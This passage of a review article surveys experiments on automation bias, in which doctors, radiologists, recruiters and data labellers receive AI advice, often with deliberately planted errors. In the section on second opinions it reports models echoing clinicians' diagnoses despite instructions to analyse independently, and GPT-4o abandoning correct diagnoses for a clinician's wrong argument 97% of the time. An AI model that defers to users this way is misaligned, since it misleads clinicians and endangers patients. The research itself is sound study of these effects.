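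In cases where the AI missed cancers, readers detected a median of 71% of them when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. In cases where the AI raised a false alarm, readers did better with the AI, correctly clearing a median of 39%, compared with 21% when they worked alone.

One possible reason is that a reader can inspect a marked spot and dismiss it, but nothing directs her to a spot the AI left unmarked. The eye-tracking data only modestly support the idea that readers stopped looking. In cases where the AI missed the cancer, they fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a drop of about 6%, while sensitivity nearly halved. Some readers may have looked at the cancer without taking it in, which is one of the two forms of automation bias that Parasuraman and Manzey described.

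### Drafts without planted errors

A draft can also change a decision when nobody has tampered with it. *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) studied this at a Boston hospital in 2023. GPT-4 wrote 100 messages from invented cancer patients, an oncologist edited them for realism, and GPT-4 drafted a reply to each. Six radiation oncologists first answered 26 messages each as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them fit to send.

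The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160. Two other doctors coded the replies for ten kinds of content. The content of the edited replies differed clearly from that of the replies the doctors had written alone, but the researchers detected no difference in content between the edited replies and GPT-4's drafts.

The drafts differed from the doctors' own replies in content as well as length. They contained more patient education, self-care advice and contingency plans, but were less likely to tell the patient to come in or to say what the doctor would do next. For the patient on warfarin, this could mean getting a helpful paragraph about painkillers instead of an instruction to come to the clinic today.

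The doctors also agreed with one another more when they worked from drafts. Average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.10 for replies written without a draft and 0.52 for edited drafts, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Chen and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to phrase their own. Two doctors who start from the same draft will agree about everything they both leave in, so higher agreement is weak evidence that the replies got better.

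The doctors saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of their 156 ratings of the drafts, and a risk of death in one. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or what the patient should do about it. But the doctors rated the drafts before editing. The experiment is strong evidence that the drafts influenced doctors' replies, but Chen and colleagues did not establish whether the edited replies were safer or more dangerous than the doctors' own. Some of the change was probably welcome, since a busy doctor who writes 34 words may be glad to send a fuller explanation that she had no time to write.

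The reasons given in a draft can also influence readers. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 experiment in which Song and colleagues asked ten readers to diagnose 100 chest-imaging cases. The readers saw suggestions and written rationales from one of two setups. GPT-5 worked from radiologists' descriptions of the images and was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o worked from the images themselves and was right in 27%. The researchers therefore had many wrong suggestions to study without inserting any deliberately.

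When the rationale was better, readers rejected fewer correct suggestions but also accepted more wrong ones. Higher rationale quality raised the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 71%. In one case, the patient had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura (the lining of the lungs), a benign-sounding condition, but the model suggested synovial sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer. Its rationale described the mass in convincing detail and scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis. Greater expertise lowered the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 46%.

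This seems to conflict with the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations made people accept fewer wrong answers. The results may differ because the maze explanations were easier to check. A person can trace a proposed route through a maze and see whether it hits a wall. A rationale for a diagnosis can describe a scan accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion, so checking the description won't reveal the error. However, Song and colleagues did not assign good and bad rationales at random, so the cases that produced persuasive wrong rationales may have been ones that would mislead a radiologist anyway.

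### Errors doctors would have made anyway

A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as a model may have copied it or made the mistake independently. To tell which, experimenters need to know what she would have answered without the model, and two studies tried to find this out in different ways.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with help from an AI that detects and counts cells. This AI was also an image detector rather than a language model, and the researchers did not plant its errors.

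Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum a laboratory needs for a common form of DNA sequencing. Across the 560 assisted estimates, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. These switches corrected 29 wrong estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong, the latter being about 7% of all assisted estimates.

The AI improved the experts' estimates on average, even though wrong reversals outnumbered right ones. Without a time limit, their estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points alone and 11.7 with the AI. Both can be true because a small shift across the 25% threshold changes the verdict, while a large improvement from 80% to 60% doesn't. The average error could therefore be misleading if a laboratory only needs to know whether a sample is above the threshold.

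The experts distinguished between good and bad advice, but imperfectly. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model that treats each final estimate as a mixture of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of this difference may be an artefact. If an expert's first estimate was unusually poor, a second attempt would probably be closer to the truth, and therefore to an accurate AI estimate, even if the expert never saw the AI's estimate.

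The same uncertainty affects the 38 wrong reversals. An expert who estimates 24% one day may estimate 27% two weeks later without any help. The study had no group that estimated twice without the AI, so it can't separate the AI's influence from ordinary inconsistency.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. A diagnostic assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses. The doctors saw these suggestions in 140 randomly chosen consultations but not in the other 120.

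The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of those (56.9%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, doctors still matched it in 19 of 47 consultations (40.4%). This comparison suggests that doctors would have made about 21 of the 29 matching errors without seeing the suggestion, so looking only at the assisted consultations could overstate the assistant's influence.

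The adjusted difference between visible and hidden suggestions was 17 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), so the experiment is too small to rule out either no effect or a very large one. It does show that doctors and models can fail on the same cases.

Without advice, doctors would probably make planted errors less often than the assistant's natural errors. The natural errors arose from the same misleading symptoms that the doctors had to interpret, whereas researchers choose planted errors and insert them into cases. The 40% figure therefore should not be subtracted from the results of Biro or Dratsch, but it is a reason to include a hidden-advice group in future experiments.

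### How 7% and 45% can both be right

The published rates look contradictory until one checks what the researchers counted, and out of what total.

| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour-cell estimates | Correct first answers that experts abandoned for the AI's wrong one | All 560 assisted estimates | 7% |
| Drafted patient messages | Wrong drafts that doctors sent unedited | Wrong drafts only | 35–45% |
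| Drafted patient messages | Wrong drafts that doctors sent without fixing the error | Wrong drafts only | 67% |
| Simulated consultations | First diagnoses that matched a wrong visible suggestion | Consultations with a wrong visible suggestion | 57% |
| Replies to cancer patients | Ratings that saw a risk of severe harm in the unedited draft | All 156 ratings | 7% |

The pathology figure includes all the estimates in which the AI was right, so no harmful reversal was possible. The message figure leaves out the 14 drafts that had no errors. If we count Biro's results the way Rosbach and colleagues counted theirs, the two figures are almost the same. Four of the 18 drafts were wrong, and doctors sent 35–45% of those unedited, or 8–10% of all the drafts they handled.

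The two studies still differ in a way that no change of denominator can remove. The pathology experts recorded an answer before they saw the AI's, so the researchers could tell when an expert had abandoned a correct one. Biro's doctors saw the draft before they recorded any judgement, so those who sent a wrong draft unedited may have changed their minds, shared the mistake from the start or barely read it. The pathology study's 7% also leaves out every expert who was wrong both times, even if good advice or a more careful second look would have led them to the right answer.

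The 7% from the cancer-message study is the share of the model's drafts that were dangerous before any doctor edited them, which is a different measure again.

### Flawed advice compared with no advice

Dratsch and Qazi both compared doctors who received wrong advice with doctors, or cases, that received right advice. This design measures how much worse wrong advice is than right advice. But a hospital deciding whether to buy a model is choosing between advice that is sometimes wrong and no advice.

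An earlier trial by Qazi's group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, included a no-model arm. Its participants were also doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use language models. They scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources alone. In the planted-error trial, the doctors who received flawed advice in half their cases scored 73.3%, far higher than the doctors without a model in the earlier trial. The comparison is loose, because the trials had different participants and may have used different vignettes, but it makes it hard to conclude from the planted-error trial that the doctors would have been better off without the model.

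American doctors gained much less. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to use conventional resources either alone or with GPT-4. Sánchez reports median scores of 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, and an adjusted difference of 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

These two trials imply very different limits on how many errors a hospital could tolerate. By the estimate above, flawed advice in Qazi's trial lowered performance by about 28 points per affected case. If good advice adds only 2 points, as in Goh's trial, a model does net harm once more than about 7% of its advice is wrong. If good advice adds 27.5 points, the adjusted gain in the earlier Pakistani trial, a model does net harm only when nearly all of its advice is wrong. The real thresholds would be somewhat higher,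 because the unaltered models in both trials presumably made some mistakes too. Neither threshold is reliable, since the calculation mixes different doctors and cases, but the gap between them shows how much the answer depends on the missing comparison.

In one experiment, Cusacovich and colleagues compared doctors who could see an assistant's suggestions with doctors who could not. The assistant's errors occurred naturally, and its main suggestion was wrong in more than a third of consultations. Doctors who could see the suggestions still included the correct diagnosis among their top three more often (74.6% of consultations against 62.3%, after adjustment). Their first choice was also right more often (57.0% against 47.8%), but chance could explain that difference. The gains were largest in the hardest cases, and doctors did about 8 points worse with the assistant in the easiest quarter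 of cases. However, the researchers defined difficulty by how the unassisted doctors had performed, which can create or exaggerate such a pattern.

The comparison favours the assistant because doctors in both conditions had to work without reference books, websites or colleagues, and access to these might have narrowed the gap. One of the study's listed affiliations is the company that makes the assistant.

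For drafted documents, the closest equivalent is a small pilot by Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*. Three readers, two of them still in training, each reported on 20 chest CT scans. For half the scans they edited a drafted report, and for the other half a standard template that describes a normal chest. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the scans' original reports, and the researchers used it to deliberately insert one to three errors in half of the drafts.

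An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report in those based on drafts (about 8 errors in 30 reports) and 0.38 in those based on the template (about 11 in 29). The median reporting time was 435 seconds with drafts and 573 with the template. Acosta and colleagues conclude that drafts can save time without losing accuracy, but the pilot recorded so few errors that it could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. GPT-4 also had unusually good information for its drafts, because it worked from a human radiologist's report. A model that had to read the scan itself would probably make different mistakes. Four of the researchers work part-time for a company that develops AI for radiology.

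### Frequent errors and absent patients

These experiments include a very high proportion of bad advice. Qazi planted errors in half the cases, Acosta in half the drafts, Dratsch in 30% of the later suggestions and Biro in 22% of the replies. In the mammography eye-tracking study, the AI was wrong in 28 of 60 cases. Researchers do this because if only 2% of drafts were wrong, a doctor would have to review 200 of them to encounter four errors.

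Current models make far fewer errors than this in routine work. Even in 2023, raters warned of severe harm or death in only about 8% of their ratings of GPT-4's drafts, and models have improved a great deal since. Natural error rates can still be high when researchers deliberately pick difficult cases, as Cusacovich and colleagues did, but such cases are a small part of an ordinary clinic's work.

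An experiment with a high error rate exaggerates the total damage. If scores fall by 28 points on flawed cases, errors in half the cases lower the average score by 14 points, while errors in 2% of cases would lower it by about half a point. But people check less when a tool is nearly always right, so doctors could miss a larger share of errors in practice than in the laboratory. Dratsch allowed for this by starting with ten correct suggestions, but a doctor in a clinic might see hundreds of good drafts before a bad one. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to an accurate system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

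The mammography results also depend on the mix of cases. In an eye-tracking study announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), AI support improved radiologists' detection of breast cancer. This is compatible with lower sensitivity on the cancers the AI misses, because the AI may raise radiologists' sensitivity on the much larger number it finds.

Vignettes differ from practice in other ways too. Doctors can't question the patient, examine her or phone her the next day, so they lose the information that a model is most likely to lack. They also have less reason to check, because nobody gets hurt if they are wrong. On the other hand, Qazi's doctors had an average of twelve and a half uninterrupted minutes per case, probably much more time than most doctors can give to a message in their inbox. These differences affect the results in opposite directions, and none of the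 experiments measured their combined effect.

Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure by putting a ten-second countdown on half of the images. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), the experts' reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. This fits the account in which people stop adjusting away from a suggested figure sooner when time is short. There were 19 wrong reversals in each condition, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few reversals, this difference is only suggestive. The researchers note that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from the number of cases waiting, not from a clock on each image.

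In the Madrid study, doctors could decide what to ask the simulated patients, which vignettes don't allow. But the doctors could not see pain or anxiety, and a later audit found that the simulator had departed from its instructions in 16 of the 260 consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and the notes of those who did not.

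## Experiments that change the order or presentation of advice

The doctor answering the warfarin patient reads the model's draft before forming her own view. A clinic could ask her to write down her own assessment first. It could also still show her the draft first, but add a warning, an explanation or a question she has to answer. Researchers have tested all of these approaches, mostly with diagnoses and seldom with drafted replies.

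### A trial of both orders

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders directly. In December 2024 and January 2025, they gave 70 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. The doctors used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's and point out where the two disagreed.

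In the model-first group, 27 doctors pasted the case into the system and could read its diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the human-first group, 43 doctors worked out their answers with ordinary reference sources, then pasted both the case and their answers into the system. After reading its response, they kept or revised their answers. Graders who didn't know where an answer came from scored it on a 19-point scale.

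| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors, human-first | 82% |
| Doctors, model-first | 85% |
| The model alone | 87% (median about 90%) |

The 75% comes from the human-first group's first answers, and the trial had no separate group that worked without the model. Some of the rise from 75% to 82% could therefore come from looking at the case a second time.

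The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. But the model-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. The groups did about equally well at listing evidence for and against each diagnosis. The 8.9-point result is one of several secondary comparisons and has a wide interval, so it needs to be replicated before a clinic redesigns its workflow around it.

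The groups differed in more than order. The system was supposed to show the human-first doctors a table comparing their answers with its own, but it failed to in 10% of their cases. Model-first doctors saw the table only if they wanted it. Six human-first doctors didn't follow the instructions, for instance by pasting in the case without their answers, while everyone in the model-first group did.

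### Why model-first can win even if doctors anchor

Anchoring on the model's answer can help or harm doctors, depending on how good the answer is. In this trial, the model alone scored about 12 points higher than the doctors did without it, so anchoring on its answer usually helped. This trial also had no planted errors, unlike Qazi's.

The same anchoring could make either order better, depending on whether the model is more accurate than the doctors. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the human-first group scored 6.8 points above the doctors' unaided level and the model-first group 9.9 points above it, or about 57% and 83% of the 12-point distance to the model's score. If a worse model scored 63%, which is 12 points below the doctors' unaided level, and their scores moved the same share of the distance toward it, the human-first group would fall to about 68% and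 the model-first group to about 65%. This estimate is rough because doctors would probably trust a worse model less, and average scores are a crude substitute for measuring each doctor's shift.

An experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026) isolates the effect of order better, although its anchors were not advice from an AI. Participants saw a number, the anchor, either before or after reading background information, and then estimated a quantity. Their estimates stayed closer to the anchor when they saw it first. The average distance between estimate and anchor was then 51% of the distance between the anchor and the truth, compared with 68% when they saw the anchor last.

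Even a good model made some answers worse. In 12 of the human-first cases (8%), the doctor's score for the final diagnosis and next steps fell after the doctor consulted the model. On a scale from 0 to 4, eleven of these scores fell by one point and the other by two. Scores rose in 52 cases (36%). The model-first group may have had similar losses, but they can't be counted because those doctors didn't record an answer before seeing the model's.

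### A second opinion that has read the first

In the human-first order, doctors wrote their first answers without seeing the model's analysis. They then pasted those answers in with the case, so the model read them before writing its own analysis. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's input. It seemed to ignore this instruction in some transcripts, so they checked a sample of 58 cases, 29 from each group.

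Human-first doctors had written three diagnoses for each patient. All three appeared in 48% of the model's lists for the same patients when it had been given the doctor's answers, and in 3% when it had been given only the case. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample covers only two of the six patients, but the gap for diagnoses is too large to dismiss.

The doctor may therefore mistake the model's repetition of her own diagnosis for independent confirmation. If she writes "muscle strain" and the model's list includes it, she has learned much less than if the model had suggested it without seeing her diagnosis. Amin and colleagues' calculation about two readings of the same X-ray applies here, except that the workflow created the overlap.

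The echo also complicates the comparison between the two orders. Human-first doctors may have done worse on final diagnoses and next steps because they stuck with their first answers, because the advice they received contained fewer new ideas, or both.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the reverse effect, a clinician's influence on the model, in simulations based on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested 21 versions of eight models, some of which had several settings for how long the model reasons before answering. Each version analysed a case alone and then again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. The researchers repeated this 20 times per case and told the models throughout to do their own analysis.

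When the model was given an expert's list, the share of runs in which it named at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, that share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. All 21 versions included the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain is copying, because the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis.

The researchers also wrote misleading lists that left out the correct diagnosis and suggested steps an inexperienced doctor might take. These lists lowered the models' rate of including the correct diagnosis by an average of 5.4 points, but the effect varied widely between models.

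| Model | Change after a misleading list (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | −10.4 |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all settings | −1.6 to −4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | +0.2 |

Newer models have since replaced all of these. GPT-4o is the closest of them to the system in Everett's trial, so the 48% overlap there may overstate how closely a current model would follow a doctor. When a simulated clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one 97% of the time, compared with 6–7% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. However, GPT-5 also resisted valid corrections, accepting only 26–28% of them when the clinician was right and the model wrong, while GPT-4o accepted them all.

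Lopez and colleagues found that when a clinician's notes began with a statement of doubt, such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", GPT-5 recovered the accuracy it had lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of good ones. Software could therefore add such a sentence to every message, including those from doctors who are confident but wrong. With such prompts, the share of clinicians' moderately harmful suggestions that three models repeated in more than half of runs also fell, from 24.2% to 1.2%. The share for potentially fatal suggestions barely changed, from 3.7% to 2.9%.

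For models that tend to agree with the user, Lopez and colleagues recommend having the model answer before it sees the doctor's reasoning. But the doctor then reads the model's answer before forming her own. To keep either from influencing the other, a clinic's software could send the model only the patient's case, store its answer, and reveal it after the doctor has recorded hers. Everett's system instead relied on an instruction telling the model to ignore text it had already read. Engineers can also delay messages between models to prevent such influence, as a later section describes.

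### Making people decide first

The idea of making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's predates current language models. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it in *To Trust or to Think* as one of three *cognitive forcing functions*, steps that interrupt a quick decision and make the person think. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI, not a language model, offered suggestions.

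In one experiment, one group had to choose before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. Another saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and a third waited 30 seconds for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with two ordinary designs, which showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, so in a clinic they might give the least help to staff who rarely check suggestions.

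A more recent experiment on mammograms casts doubt on how much protection a recorded first answer gives. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations with the help of an image-reading AI, rather than a language model, that suggested a BI-RADS category. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of its suggestions by one category.

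When the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion first, they followed the wrong category in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they recorded their own rating first, they switched from a correct rating to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Deciding first apparently made almost no difference. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because the radiologists might have made some of the 65 errors anyway, whereas all 61 were changes from a correct answer. If anything, this makes the human-first result look worse.

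The pathologists in the study by Rosbach and colleagues also gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own, even though they had recorded their own estimates first.

A forcing function can also be a question about the draft itself. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people who used a language model for writing tasks. Before deciding whether to accept a draft, participants reviewed the model's plan for producing it. Some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, others had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and some did both. A control group got no questions.

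Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both questions was no better, and may have been worse. For the warfarin patient, a useful question might be "What does this reply assume about her symptoms?", because it prompts the doctor to reread her message, which mentions dark stools. But the experiment did not test medical replies, and a doctor who sees the same question forty times a day may soon answer it without thinking.

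Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, proposes giving the person a smaller first task. In this prototype for grading AI-written answers, an expert first notes the facts a good answer must contain, and the model then tidies the wording and looks for those facts in the answers. Similarly, a doctor in a clinic could jot down "come in today, ask about stools" and have the model write the reply around it. Dietz does not report a user test of the design, and the expert still reads some AI-written answers while deciding what matters.

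### Accuracy cues and traffic lights

Qazi's group tried to warn doctors about particular pieces of advice. In their trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with training in AI worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green accuracy rating for each case. Each rating was an average of three, produced by models from different families.

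Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the group's earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points, so the cues may recover about half of that loss. This comparison is rough because the trials used different models and doctors. The researchers tested the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case light only together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

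Such a warning probably catches planted errors more easily than natural ones. When a researcher replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, three other good models can often recognise the mistake. But a misleading case that causes a natural error may mislead the checking models too, and the light would then be green for the errors that doctors most need to catch.

As the model improves, wrong warnings also make up a larger share of all warnings. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong drafts and 10% of right ones (these figures are invented). If half the drafts are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights are justified. If only 2% are wrong, the light turns red for 16 wrong drafts and 98 right ones out of every 1,000, so only 14% of red lights are justified. A doctor who keeps checking red-lit drafts and finding nothing wrong has good reason to start ignoring the light. The other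 four wrong drafts get a reassuring green or amber light.

### Explanations and heatmaps

Explanations are meant to let doctors judge a model's advice for themselves. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. Some worked without a model. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats, with its natural errors left in.

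| Format of the advice | Change in accuracy compared with no model (points) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% (first on the list) |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

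The result for the list is surprising because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages readers from thinking of a sixth.

Step-by-step reasoning produced the best overall results, and Spitzer and colleagues argue that it helps doctors spot the model's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with hardly any explanation. Much of the benefit seems to have come from GPT-4's own accuracy, which was 80% when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a single diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis on its list. The format's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was not detectable when the researchers kept only cases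 in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. The step-by-step group also saw only four wrong diagnoses, so the 30% depends heavily on which four they were.

For images, the most common explanation is a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the regions with the most influence on the AI's output. The radiologists in Pesapane's study used heatmaps in the last phase. With them, they followed wrong suggestions in 17.8% of model-first cases, down from 36.1%, and gave up correct ratings in 17.2% of human-first cases, down from 33.9%. The improvement was largest among the least experienced radiologists.

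Besides the small number of readers, the study has two other limitations. The radiologists had seen the same examinations in earlier phases, at least a month before. The researchers also altered the AI's suggestions after it had produced them, so the heatmaps may still have matched the original suggestions, and a visible mismatch could have alerted the readers. When an AI itself misreads a harmless shadow as cancer, its heatmap will probably highlight the shadow, which may make the mistake more convincing.

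Other studies are less encouraging. In a 2023 experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, 92 radiologists examined 15 mammograms and followed wrong suggestions just as readily with heatmaps as without them, whether or not the heatmaps came with further numerical details. A systematic review of 51 studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, found only six that explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Explanations helped in two, did harm in two, made no difference in one and had mixed effects in the last. In one of the two studies where explanations did harm, clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time on cases the researchers had deliberately chosen because the AI got them wrong.

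The two successful designs differed from an ordinary heatmap. One showed arguments for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases for the clinician to compare. Both make the reader weigh alternatives, much as the question about assumptions did in Ghosh's experiment. They were tested with only 10 and 16 clinicians, so they are promising ideas more than established remedies. The review also found that clinicians usually like explanations and say they understand them, so a hospital that surveys its staff could easily conclude that a heatmap is safe because it is popular.

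### The costs of deciding first

Doctors in Everett's trial took longer in human-first order, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 in model-first order, though the difference could be chance. Excluding the six doctors who departed from the instructions raised the human-first average to 723 seconds, and the 92-second difference was then statistically significant. An extra 92 seconds on each of 40 messages would add about an hour to a doctor's work. Messages are shorter than diagnostic cases, so the real delay would probably be smaller, but drafted replies appeal to clinics largely because clinics expect them to save time.

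Users may also resist these designs. Buçinca and colleagues' participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and Ghosh and colleagues' participants preferred the "what if" question to the question about assumptions, which was more effective. But 95% of the human-first doctors in Everett's study said they would use the system in their daily work, about the same as in the model-first group. Those doctors had volunteered for a study of AI, though, and none had to use the system every day.

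A more serious worry is that writing down a wrong answer makes a person less willing to give it up. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, recommend that accountants record an independent estimate before seeing a model's, but warn that a mistaken estimate can anchor their later judgment. They have not tested their procedure on accountants. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors' first hypothesis but hardly helped if they came afterwards.

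Everett's results are compatible with this worry but don't confirm it. In 85 human-first cases, the doctor's first answer earned less than full marks for the final diagnosis and next steps. Consulting the model raised the score in 52 of them but not in the other 33. In those 33 cases, the doctor may have stuck to a mistake, the model may have had nothing better to offer, or the model may have repeated the mistake from the doctor's answer. But Pesapane's radiologists gave up correct first ratings quite readily, which suggests that writing down an answer doesn't make people very reluctant to change it.

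To find out whether recording a first answer makes doctors less likely to correct their mistakes, researchers would have to compare doctors who record a first answer with doctors who form one without recording it. Both groups would need the same advice from a model that has seen only the case. If recording has this effect, the first group will correct fewer of its errors when the advice is right. It might also abandon fewer correct answers when the advice is wrong, and a clinic would then have to weigh the two effects using its own model's error rate.

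## Experiments in hiring, data labelling and reading summaries

Few of the experiments on doctors had more than a hundred participants, and several had ten or fewer. Researchers who study hiring, data labelling and shopping can recruit hundreds or thousands of people online, which lets them test more versions of the advice. But most of these people don't do the job for a living.

### Shortlisting job applicants

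Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to shortlist applicants for 16 occupations. Half the occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was unqualified.

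GPT-4o wrote the work histories, and the researchers used ratings from 40 other people to choose four of similar quality for each job. The researchers then added names and memberships of student and heritage organisations to signal race. All the candidates were men.

The researchers also simulated the AI's recommendations. For moderate bias, they had three language models rank résumés, then copied or reversed the rates at which those models preferred White candidates. For severe bias, the simulated AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The results for the well-paid jobs were as follows.

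| Recommendations | How often they favoured White candidates | How often people picked mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Non-White candidates only | 0% | 9% |

For the low-paid jobs, people followed severely biased recommendations about 85% of the time. They picked mostly White candidates in 41% of rounds for these jobs when they had no recommendations and in 54% when the recommendations were balanced, but this difference was not reliable.

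The 90% figure covers only rounds in which people picked three of four similar candidates and left one out, because Wilson and colleagues discarded the rounds in which someone picked the unqualified candidate. When the AI recommended only the White candidates, people left out one of the other two 90% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Because the candidates were about equally good, nobody had to turn down a better applicant to follow the AI. Letting a recommendation break a tie once is reasonable, but if a company's recruiters all break ties in favour of the same group, the company discriminates, even though each shortlist looks defensible on its own. The experiment is good evidence that people pass on a model's bias in close decisions. It doesn't show how often they would reject a clearly better candidate because the AI recommended someone else.

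Participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were still strongly influenced by them. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to pick mostly White candidates for well-paid jobs. Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy, an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. People who took the test before choosing made choices that were about 13 points less stereotyped, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

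### Confirming a model's labels

In *pre-labelling*, or pre-annotation, a model proposes a label for each item and a person confirms or corrects it. A clinic might have a model label 10,000 old messages as "urgent" or "routine" and pay people to check the labels. The clinic could then use the checked labels to train a new model, test an existing one or count how many urgent messages it receives.

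Confirming a label usually takes one click, while correcting it can take more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference matters. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers produced the figures themselves but presented them as an AI's. They modelled the wrong ones on errors that language models had made in the same task. Half of the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

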